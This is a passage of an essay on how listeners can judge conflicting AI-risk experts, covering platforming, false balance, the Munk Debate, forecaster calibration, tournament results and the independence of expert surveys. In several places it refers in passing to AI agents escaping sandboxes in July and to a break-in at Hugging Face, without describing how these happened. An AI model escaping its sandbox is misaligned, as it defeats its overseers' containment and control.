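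Peters and Nottelmann also cite evidence that people tend to make opponents' positions sound more extreme than they are. That is a good reason to let LeCun make the case for calm and Yudkowsky make the case for alarm, instead of having their critics summarise their views.

### When nobody knows who is wrong

Levy's case for refusing a speaker concerns views that the host knows to be false. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz challenged this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Epistemology and Free Speech*. She argued that if a speaker is well informed and represents a major strand of opinion in her field, her standing is a reason to be less sure that she is wrong. If she lacks the credentials, the host can decline for that reason, whatever her conclusions. Levy replied that he was confident the eminent physicist Freeman Dyson was wrong about climate change. Horowitz answered that such confidence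 should rest on the fact that many equally qualified people have studied the same data and concluded otherwise. Neither Hinton's critics nor LeCun's can point to such agreement.

Simpson and Srinivasan (2018), in *No Platforming*, defend refusal on different grounds. Universities routinely exclude people through peer review, hiring and the choice of syllabus, and could not teach or do research otherwise. Upholding a discipline's standards can therefore justify refusing a platform to a Holocaust denier, or to an oil lobbyist who misrepresents climate science, but not to an economist whose colleagues consider her competent even though they reject her opposition to welfare programmes.

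Simpson and Srinivasan admit that their account gives no clear answer when the experts in a discipline disagree about who is competent, or when one discipline considers a question settled and another does not. AI risk raises both problems, since people who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether machine learning or AI safety is the relevant field. The mathematician Alan Sokal (2026) argues in *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to “Disciplinary Competence”* that evidence must decide whether a question is settled, and warns that talk of competence can disguise the suppression of dissent. He would judge a proposed talk or article by its content and ignore the author's credentials. A television producer who needs a guest by the evening cannot do this because, unlike a seminar organiser with a draft, she has nothing to read beforehand.

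Xin (2026), in *not up for debate?*, questions whether a host's decision should depend at all on an issue being epistemically settled. She calls an issue settled when the evidence and cogent arguments support only one side. Even then, she argues, refusing the other side a platform may deepen distrust of universities. When an issue is unsettled, a debate may silence people if some of the views expressed stigmatise them. Her main example is trans people, and it is hard to find a close equivalent in the dispute over AI.

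Her discussion of "tipping" issues, a term from the education researcher Diane Hess, applies better. People disagree about both the answer to such a question and whether it is still open. Huang, who puts the chance of extinction at 0%, and Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of it, both treat the question as closed. If a host excluded everyone whom either man thinks obviously wrong, few guests would remain.

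So a host has no good reason to refuse a speaker for her conclusion on an unsettled question, though he may still refuse one who misreports evidence, whichever side she is on. An invitation is still evidence, and it can mislead an audience even though nobody knows who is right about AI, for example by suggesting that the guest's view is typical of her field. Horowitz conceded this point to Levy. Another commenter pointed out that, conversely, a view that hosts never put on stage will look rarer than it is.

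### False balance

Hosts often try to be fair by inviting one person from each side. If nearly all experts are on the same side, this makes them look more evenly divided than they are. The best-known example is climate change. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, cites Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) as finding that equal time for climate sceptics misrepresented an overwhelming scientific consensus. Grimes (2019), in *A dangerous balancing act*, likewise complains that deniers received roughly as much coverage as the consensus did.

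The public has underestimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, about 97% of publishing climate scientists agreed, while the public's estimates ranged from 57% to 67%. The paper attributes part of the gap to lobbyists who look like experts but rarely are. It doesn't establish how much of the gap came from media outlets pairing guests with opposing views.

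A listener cannot infer how a field is divided from a debate between two experts, because the organiser always picks one from each side. If two climate scientists were instead drawn at random, they would disagree about 6% of the time in a field divided 97 to 3 and half the time in an evenly divided field. Seeing them disagree would then favour an even split by more than 8 to 1, and a listener who began undecided between the two divisions would become 90% confident in the even split. In an organised debate, the experts disagree however the field is divided, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's confidence should stay at 50%.

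The same mistake does little harm if the field really is divided. In a field split 60 to 40, two experts drawn at random would disagree 48% of the time, and a one-on-one debate would leave roughly the right impression.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the cosmologist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in a Toronto concert hall. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and the audience voted before and after the debate. The first vote was 67% for and 33% against, according to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the resolution and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners.

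The swing in the Munk debate's audience vote is too small and uncertain to show who argued better. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change, and people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If 9% of each side had changed their minds, support for the motion would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3, for the same net change. Both teams would then have been equally persuasive, and LeCun and Mitchell would have won only because they had more opponents to convert. One attendee also reported that the page for the closing vote would not load, so the two votes may not have come from the same people.

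Even a clear win would not have shown who was right. Levy remarks that a creationist can beat an evolutionary biologist in a debate, because winning depends on presentation as much as on substance.

Prominent researchers do disagree about AI, so the line-up was not false balance of the kind found in climate coverage. But it put one Turing laureate on each side, when the three laureates are split two to one. Asking for a yes or a no distorted the disagreement more. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could vote either way, depending on whether she thinks 5% amounts to a threat. Dividing the speakers into teams also hid disagreements between allies. According to one viewer, who favoured Bengio and Tegmark, LeCun argued mainly that nobody would be stupid enough to build a superintelligent machine without knowing how to control it, while Mitchell thought people were extremely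 unlikely to build anything uncontrollable in the foreseeable future. LeCun's claim is about how engineers and companies behave and Mitchell's is a forecast about technology, and either could be false while the other was true.

### Godfathers and laureates

In *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Munk Debates introduced Bengio as one of the world's leading AI experts and mentioned his Turing Award, "the Nobel Prize of Computing". The same sentence says that he shared the award with LeCun, who would argue against him in the debate.

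A prize winner is also chosen from many candidates, so by Levy's reasoning the prize is evidence, but only about what the judges examined. The friend's doctorate mattered to the restaurant bill because adding up a bill is mathematics. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The committee had no reason to consider whether he could predict how governments would handle a runaway system, but viewers can't tell that from the caption "Nobel laureate".

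"Godfather of AI" is an informal nickname that journalists copy from each other. They have used it for Hinton when he warns about AI and for LeCun in the headline that reported his "zero concerns", so readers can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

Titles also make it easy to count the same evidence twice. If a producer invites Hinton because he has a Nobel Prize, she relies on the prize committee's judgement and adds none of her own. A viewer who is impressed first by the prize and then by the invitation makes the same mistake that produced the 94% in the table. This mistake is most likely with the most decorated speakers, because hosts have the least reason to look into them further.

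Speakers also have some responsibility for how audiences understand their expertise, although the host usually writes the caption. Sokal quotes a 1997 UNESCO recommendation that academics who speak publicly on matters outside their expertise avoid misleading people about what that expertise is. Hinton partly does this when he says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

### What a host can do short of refusing

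Daily Nous distinguishes between endorsing a speaker, including her in a discussion, merely mentioning her views, and ignoring them. A host who wants to include someone without endorsing her can start by stating her field and why she was invited. "Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to work out how neural networks learn" gives viewers more information than "the godfather of AI" does. A caption could identify Coxon as someone who trained models at two AI companies and has just resigned from one of them. If Levy is right that only facts about a speaker's selection can weaken the authority an invitation adds, giving this information may weaken it more than booking an opponent would.

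Hosts can also report how opinion is distributed. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, discuss two ways to do so when the evidence is lopsided, as it is on vaccination. A host can invite more defenders of the consensus than deniers, or warn the audience beforehand that a balanced panel may mislead them. Inviting guests in proportion is harder with AI risk, because the host would need to know what share of researchers holds each view, and those shares may vary with the outcome and period in question. A warning is easier, because the host need only explain that the programme chose one guest from each side and that this doesn't show how many researchers agree with each guest.

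The format matters too. Veber suggests giving a credible expert part of the hour to raise objections, and Peters and Nottelmann think a crank can take over a lecture more easily than a discussion with an expert in the room. Before the Munk Debate, Rudyard Griffiths interviewed each of the four debaters for The Hub (2023). In an interview, guests have no opponent to beat and more time to explain themselves.

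That time is most useful if the interviewer asks for reasons. Hinton could say which steps towards extinction he thinks likely and which he is guessing at. LeCun could explain why better sandboxes would hold a system far more capable than the agents that escaped in July. Xin cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher's warning that open debate may undermine trust in real experts when listeners can't assess technical claims, and she recommends careful framing and moderation. An interviewer can ask each guest for the strongest objection to his own view, then put his answer to someone who holds that objection. Audiences tend to believe whoever sounds surest, so the interviewer could also ask what the guest predicted a few years ago and whether it happened.

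## Confidence, calibration and track records

A well-calibrated speaker's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Overconfidence is a mismatch between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen, so nobody can detect it from tone of voice or the size of a number. A guest who sounds certain about extinction may therefore be justified in that certainty. An astronomer who gives tomorrow's sunrise a 99.99% chance isn't overconfident, but a commentator whose 60% forecasts come true only half the time is, even if he sounds modest.

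Jensen Huang's 0% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty are both extreme estimates, but that alone doesn't show that either man is overconfident. A critic would have to collect other claims the same man made with equal confidence and count how many came true.

### Why people believe confident speakers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence also made students think the adviser knew more, and in the third it made them think the adviser had been right more often.

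Price and Stone explain this by a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people take a surer adviser to be more knowledgeable and more often correct. The rule can fail badly. An adviser who picks ten stocks with 90% confidence will be right about the same number of them as one who picks the same ten with 70% confidence. The third experiment suggested that even students who enjoy hard thinking preferred the overconfident adviser, and did so more strongly than the others.

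Listeners do stop favouring a confident speaker when they see the speaker make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with invented court cases. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the test in more detail. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a transcript. When the witness made no mistake, students found her more credible if she was absolutely sure. When she put a thief's departure an hour and a half too early, they found her less credible if she had been sure than if she had admitted doubt.

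In a second study, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first they favoured the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they switched to the one who had been unsure. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from similar experiments that people rely on a speaker's confidence only when they have nothing better to go on, and stop once they can see whether it matches the speaker's accuracy.

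That is encouraging, but television audiences seldom see the mistake. The error in the second study was also unrelated to the accident. Participants treated it as a sign of how the witness handles her own memory in general, which is reasonable when both memories are from the same day. It is less obvious that an error about chatbots should count for much in judging a forecast of extinction.

Some people escape the penalty for overconfidence. In the experiments reported in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2018), participants met potential advisers who expressed confidence either in words or through their manner, and then learned how well the advisers had performed. Advisers who had overclaimed in words lost standing, but those who had only looked confident still came across better than cautious ones, unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that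 could turn out false. A media guest who smiles and shakes his head at the idea of extinction, or who looks stricken by it, has made no claim that anyone can check later.

### Political experts and the limelight

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years checking the predictions of 284 experts on politics and economics. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) gives some 28,000. The two figures probably describe the same data. Jason Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that Tetlock asked people to rate three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. Three times 28,000 is 84,000, which is close to the higher figure.

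In Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple formula that predicted more of the same. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or political views. Using terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called forecasters "hedgehogs" if they explained everything by one big idea and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and often said "however". The foxes did modestly better than random guessing, and the hedgehogs did worse.

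In Tetlock (2006), *Expert political judgment*, the more famous experts tended to have the thinking style that went with worse forecasts. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary of the book, that the better known experts are, the less reliable their guesses are likely to be. The book's own figures are milder. Balanced thinkers were less prominent, with a correlation of 0.28. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 59 in 100 of the more balanced half of experts would also be in the less prominent half, against 50 if there were no relation. That is far too weak to infer that Hinton or LeCun has bad judgement because he is famous. Tetlock adds that the causation surely runs both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek attention.

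Critics of the warnings could make a stronger case with Tetlock's article *The problem with punditry*. Between 1985 and 2005, experts he calls "doomsters" gave a 70% probability to bleak scenarios that occurred 12% of the time. They expected countries including Canada, India and Belgium to break up. But "boomsters", who forecast soaring markets and peace in the Middle East, did almost as badly, giving a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time. Both groups expected too much change, which is a reason to distrust anyone who promises that AI will soon cure all disease as well as anyone who says it will soon kill us.

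Experts can do much better under other conditions. An American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011, and *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and trained people working in teams got it down to 1%. The training included advice to ask how often similar events had happened before and to average several opinions.

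Moore and colleagues point out that Tetlock's experts lacked training, practice, prompt feedback and incentives for accuracy. An AI researcher asked in an interview for a probability of extinction lacks all four.

### How to score a forecast

The tournament's organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

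The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

| What the forecaster says | Penalty for the seven that happen | Penalty for the three that don't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 7 × 0.3² = 0.63 | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 0.21 |
| 50% every time | 7 × 0.5² = 1.75 | 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 | 0.25 |
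| 90% for the seven, 10% for the three | 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 | 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who says 90% every time scores no better than one who always says 50%, because his three misses cancel out what he gained on the other seven predictions. Tetlock found this pattern of 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. The last row shows that the score doesn't penalize confidence itself, so a forecaster who can tell which events will happen should predict them with high confidence. The forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which seven events will happen.

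Goldman counted track records among a novice's best evidence about experts, but following them can harm a group if everyone does it. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulates scientists who estimate how often a weighted coin lands heads and can see one another's past scores. When the scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards colleagues with the best records, the group became less accurate than when each relied only on her own coin tosses, and worse at recognising its real experts, because it converged too early on a few people's opinions. Real scientists share arguments as well as conclusions, so the effect may be weaker outside the model. Huang also notes that a top scientist who takes on only very hard questions may have a poor record.

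### Four predictions about AI

Anyone who has talked about AI in public for ten years has said something foolish and something prescient, so a critic can make any speaker look good or bad by choosing which statements to quote. The table therefore applies the same rule to every speaker. It uses the claim about technology that opponents like to cite against them, provided the speaker made it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and later events help show whether it was right.

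| Speaker | Claim | What happened | Later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, at a Toronto conference in 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outdo them within five years | Hospitals went on training and hiring radiologists, who now use AI for parts of their work | Told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only reading images; wrong on timing, not direction |
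| LeCun, on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 | Not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots trained mainly on text were answering such questions within about a year | Still argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works |
| Marcus, in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022 | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | Systems built on deep learning kept improving, though they still state falsehoods | Maintained in 2024 that the same basic problems remained |
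| Yudkowsky, in writings from about 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would by default destroy humanity | It did not arrive | Has disowned his writings from that period |

All four look bad because the rule picks out mistakes. The rule can't show who is more accurate on average, but the mistakes differ in important ways.

Hinton overestimated how quickly software would replace radiologists. Radiologists do more than read images, and hospitals, regulators and insurers decide how fast software replaces anyone. His error therefore casts more doubt on his forecasts about society than on his judgement of what networks can learn. People could tell he was wrong because he gave a deadline.

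LeCun erred in his own subject and in the other direction. He had said that the information was not in any text, but the chatbots evidently got it from somewhere. He might fairly reply that a correct answer about a table doesn't prove that a machine understands tables. Still, the example should make listeners a little warier when he says that a certain kind of system can never do something.

Marcus's claim is the hardest to score because he named no test that a system would have to fail. If the "wall" meant reliability, the citations that models have invented since then support him, but if it meant progress in general, he was wrong. Yudkowsky's forecast is the oldest and the most dramatic failure. He made it when he was about twenty, so it would be harsh to weigh it as heavily as something he said last year. Still, it was a confident forecast of extinction from a new technology, and he now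 makes another such forecast.

### The forecasting tournament

A fairer comparison asks different people for numerical forecasts on the same questions before the outcomes are known. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this from June to October 2022. The organisers recruited superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and experts on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants argued with each other and could win prizes for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers hoped the two groups would converge on good estimates of the dangers, but that for most of the risks they didn't.

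The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table below shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows concern standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
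| Score on MMLU, questions from many school and university subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Two people who warn about AI had publicly forecast the Olympiad result. In an online exchange in late 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, settled on 8%. Yudkowsky's Brier score is at most 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano, 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky's forecast was the best of the four, and gave the gold medal about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. But this is only one event,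 and someone who expected every advance to come early would also have scored well on it.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected more change in green technology, and there they were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect it to move fast, and in 2022 that happened to be right about AI.

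Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average forecaster ahead of five in six others.

The most important result for a listener is that the institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run dangers. If the more accurate participants had given higher or lower estimates than the rest, outsiders would have had a reason to lean that way. A good record on questions that resolve within three years was therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100. The sample was small and few of the questions were about AI, so the study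 could have missed a weak relation.

As a stand-in for accuracy that doesn't require a long wait, the organisers also asked participants to predict what other participants would say, on the theory that people who understand opposing views are better judges. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper takes this as a sign that the people who best understand their opponents see less danger.

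A less interesting explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, and someone with a typical opinion will usually be right. If most participants gave low estimates, those with low estimates would predict their colleagues well without understanding anyone's arguments. A fairer test would ask each side to explain the other's reasoning and let the other side grade the explanation.

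### What a quiet year shows

Forecasts of extinction are much harder to score than forecasts about mathematics contests. Suppose that someone puts the risk at 10% over ten years and that the danger is the same every year, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The chance of getting through any one year is then

0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.99

Suppose one person warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, with the same risk each year, and another thinks there is no risk. A year without catastrophe is about 0.99 times as likely if the first person is right as if the second is. A listener who was undecided between the two views would go from 50% to 49.7% confidence in the warning after one quiet year, and to 47.4% after ten. It would take about 66 quiet years to halve the odds that the warning was right.

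More extreme warnings are easier to test. A 95% risk spread evenly over ten years implies a 26% chance of disaster each year, so five quiet years would cut the odds that the warning is right to less than a quarter of what they were. But Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, so quiet years before then don't count against him.

The risk is also unlikely to be constant. If AI grows more capable each year, most of a decade's risk may fall near the end. Someone who thinks all of it falls in the last three years expects the first seven to be quiet, as Jensen Huang does, so seven quiet years wouldn't be evidence for one view over the other.

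Scoring forecasts of human extinction also favours lower estimates, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred and the higher estimates proved more accurate. If humanity survives the next ten years, someone who gave a 0% chance of extinction in that period will have a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who gave 10% will have a slightly worse score of 0.01.

Events short of extinction can give a listener more evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who think AI is seriously dangerous would have given a 60% chance to an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face by now, and people who think it is safe would have given 20%. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and cancelling it would take more than a century of quiet years. But both sides explained the break-in only afterwards. LeCun's account, that careless engineers had built leaky sandboxes, would have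 been a much better test of his view if he had said in advance how often such escapes should happen once engineers built better ones.

### Whether p(doom) figures mean anything

Some critics think people should stop giving estimates of extinction risk, since years may pass before any can be scored. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a percentage with no past cases or accepted theory behind it only makes a hunch look scientific. A September 2026 commentary in Big Technology called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the predictions science fiction for now.

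The complaint about false precision seems right. Estimates from the fifths of tournament participants described above ranged from 0.4% to 32%, a factor of 80, after months in which participants could read each other's arguments. With a spread that wide, nobody can tell 10% from 12%, and a newspaper that reports a move from one to the other is reporting noise.

But people who avoid giving numbers still judge how likely the danger is. Big Technology also says that it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely, which implies that the chance is not negligible, and that is a rough probability. Aryeh Englander, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor online, noted that they had said policies restricting AI were likely to *increase* the risk. He argued that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can confidently say that either. He concluded that governments should look for policies that would do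 some good across a range of estimates, not that they should restrict AI.

Numbers also make it harder to be vague. Moore and colleagues point out that forecasts in words are hard to score or combine and let forecasters escape accountability. "A real possibility" can mean 2% to one listener and 40% to another. If Hinton had said only that he was worried, nobody could have seen that his estimate is much closer to Hubinger's than to LeCun's.

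How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If a law on testing AI systems were worth passing only when the risk was above 1%, legislators who believe 5% and those who believe 20% would both vote for it, so they would have no reason to argue about which figure is right. Legislators would vote differently if some agreed with Hinton, who thinks it foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and others with Jensen Huang, who says 0%.

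Some risk professionals doubt that more precise probability estimates would be useful even if people could make them. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and colleagues by practitioners in insurance and risk management, argues that decision makers are usually not well equipped to handle probabilities, and asks for evidence that better estimates bring them real benefits. This objection seems largely fair for extinction, where the size of the loss matters as much as its probability, though it supports giving rough estimates more than giving none.

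A p(doom) figure is therefore about as informative as a speaker's answer to "negligible, small or large?". It becomes more informative if the speaker adds forecasts that will resolve sooner. The tournament's participants did this when they estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) exists. The experts said 9% and the superforecasters 1%. Hinton and LeCun could each forecast how many of next year's AI agents will escape a well-built sandbox.

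## Agreement among experts: surveys, open letters and panels

A listener who cannot choose between Hinton and LeCun by their past forecasts can ask how many other researchers agree with each. Goldman lists such agreement as a possible source of evidence for novices. He treats a doctorate as a form of agreement, because examiners award it to people who have mastered methods and facts that the examiners accept. But he argues that agreement among a hundred experts can be no stronger as evidence than the opinion of one.

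### Followers and independent believers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who questions a hundred of them learns no more than he would from asking the guru. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when another person repeats it without checking.

He shows why with likelihood ratios. Suppose that one researcher affirms a claim and a second then agrees with him. The ratio for the two opinions together is:

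ratio for both = ratio for the first × P(second agrees, if the claim is true) / P(second agrees, if it is false)

Both probabilities in the fraction are conditional on the first researcher having affirmed the claim. A blind follower is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 and her opinion adds nothing. Someone who agrees with the first researcher only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if that percentage is the same either way. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

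The table uses invented probabilities. The listener starts at 50% and has already heard the first researcher, whose statement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised his estimate to 67%.

| How the second researcher forms her opinion | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio for both | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever the first one says | 1 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
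| Goes along four times in five, whatever the facts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 67% |
| Checks his reasons and sometimes finds a mistake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | 75% |
| Studies the question separately and is equally reliable | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 80% |

A second researcher can be useful without working in isolation. She can start from the first researcher's reasons, think of objections he never considered and find that those objections fail. If a reader became worried after reading Yudkowsky, her worry may still be partly independent evidence, provided she would have noticed a flaw in his argument.

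A small group can also outweigh a large one. Suppose ten researchers at one company affirm a claim, but nine of them simply adopt the tenth's view, while two others who studied the question separately deny it. If the ten together have a likelihood ratio of 2 and each denial has a ratio of 1/2, the ratios multiply to 1/2, and a listener's credence falls from 50% to 33%. A listener who counted all twelve as independent would instead be more than 99% confident that the claim was true. In Goldman's own example, he would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

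### Coady's reply

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) grants that going by the numbers is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that a qualified version of the practice is defensible.

A loyal follower could add evidence through her choice of leader. Suppose a listener thinks a professor is 50% likely to be well informed. If he is, he affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and if he isn't, he affirms half of each. Hearing him affirm a claim raises the listener's confidence in it from 50% to 65%. The listener then learns that a student who could have joined any laboratory chose this professor's after watching him work, and that students choose a professor this way three times as often when he is well informed. The listener should now be 72.5% confident in the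 claim, even if the student repeats everything the professor says.

Goldman could answer that this student is not a non-discriminating reflector, because well-informed professors affirm more truths, and a student who chooses them is therefore likelier to agree with a claim when it is true. His arithmetic still holds, but the example shows that it's a mistake to dismiss a researcher just because she defers to Hinton or LeCun, without considering how she came to trust him. The evidence that followers can add is also limited. However many students choose this professor, their choices can only show that he is well informed, and his word would then raise the listener's confidence to 80% at most.

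Coady thinks Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people announce their opinions one after another, taking account of earlier ones. Suppose every researcher has a private impression that is right two times in three. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even against her own impression, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. A hundred unanimous announcements are then based on only two impressions, and they are all wrong one time in five. Several of the AI company employees who backed Coxon in September posted in reply to him and could read one another's posts, though that doesn't show that they copied one another.

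### How many opinions a crowd contains

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as a crowd whose errors are correlated:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 100/30.7, or about 3. Asking 10,000 people instead barely changes it, because the result can never exceed 1/r. Ten people whose errors are unrelated would provide more information than either group. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because shared error is hard to measure when nobody knows the answer.

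Language models are probably an extreme case of respondents who agree because they share sources. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI Impacts, a research group, put the same question to AI researchers in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk doesn't count the models' answers as 241 separate judgements, because they probably echo training data that includes published surveys. Surveys, experts or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. A chatbot's estimate may therefore repeat a survey's result rather than independently confirm it.

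Human researchers share influences too, even when they don't work for the same AI company. Most of the ten or so safety researchers in a survey discussed below had attended the same Cambridge fellowship. Machine learning researchers who see no great danger have often taken similar courses and spent years watching their systems fail at simple tasks, which may lead them all to underrate future systems.

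The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may treat experts as independent of one another. That seems a sensible default when the novice knows nothing about the experts, but a novice who has read even a little about AI risk knows of many connections among the people involved.

### Whom the surveys counted and what they asked

Surveys reach researchers whom journalists have not interviewed. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, reports the results. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, and Karanam, a member of the team, coded the answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk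 and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a much smaller group about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the panel's early forecasts.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to answer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 authors from six leading conferences and journals | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
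| UCL | Over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk | Karanam |
| Field | 111 people, mostly academics | Whether they agree with nine statements | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% say such risks are overstated | Field |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | American AI experts | Effect of AI on the United States over 20 years | 56% expect a positive one, against 17% of American adults | Portfolio |
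| Forecasting Research Institute | Its expert panel | Chance that AI solves or helps solve a famous open mathematics problem by 2040 | 30% in the lowest quarter, 81% in the highest | Wladawsky-Berger |

AI Impacts counted as experts people who had published at one of the six venues in 2023. That includes many specialists in image recognition or robotics who may never have studied extinction risk. It also probably leaves out many people at the leading AI companies, which, as Portfolio notes, publish less than they used to. The sample therefore has too few colleagues of Coxon and Hubinger, who know the newest systems best.

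Only 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, so the views of the rest are unknown. When three versions of the question are pooled, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with such views were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their share of everyone invited would be about 34%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 68%.

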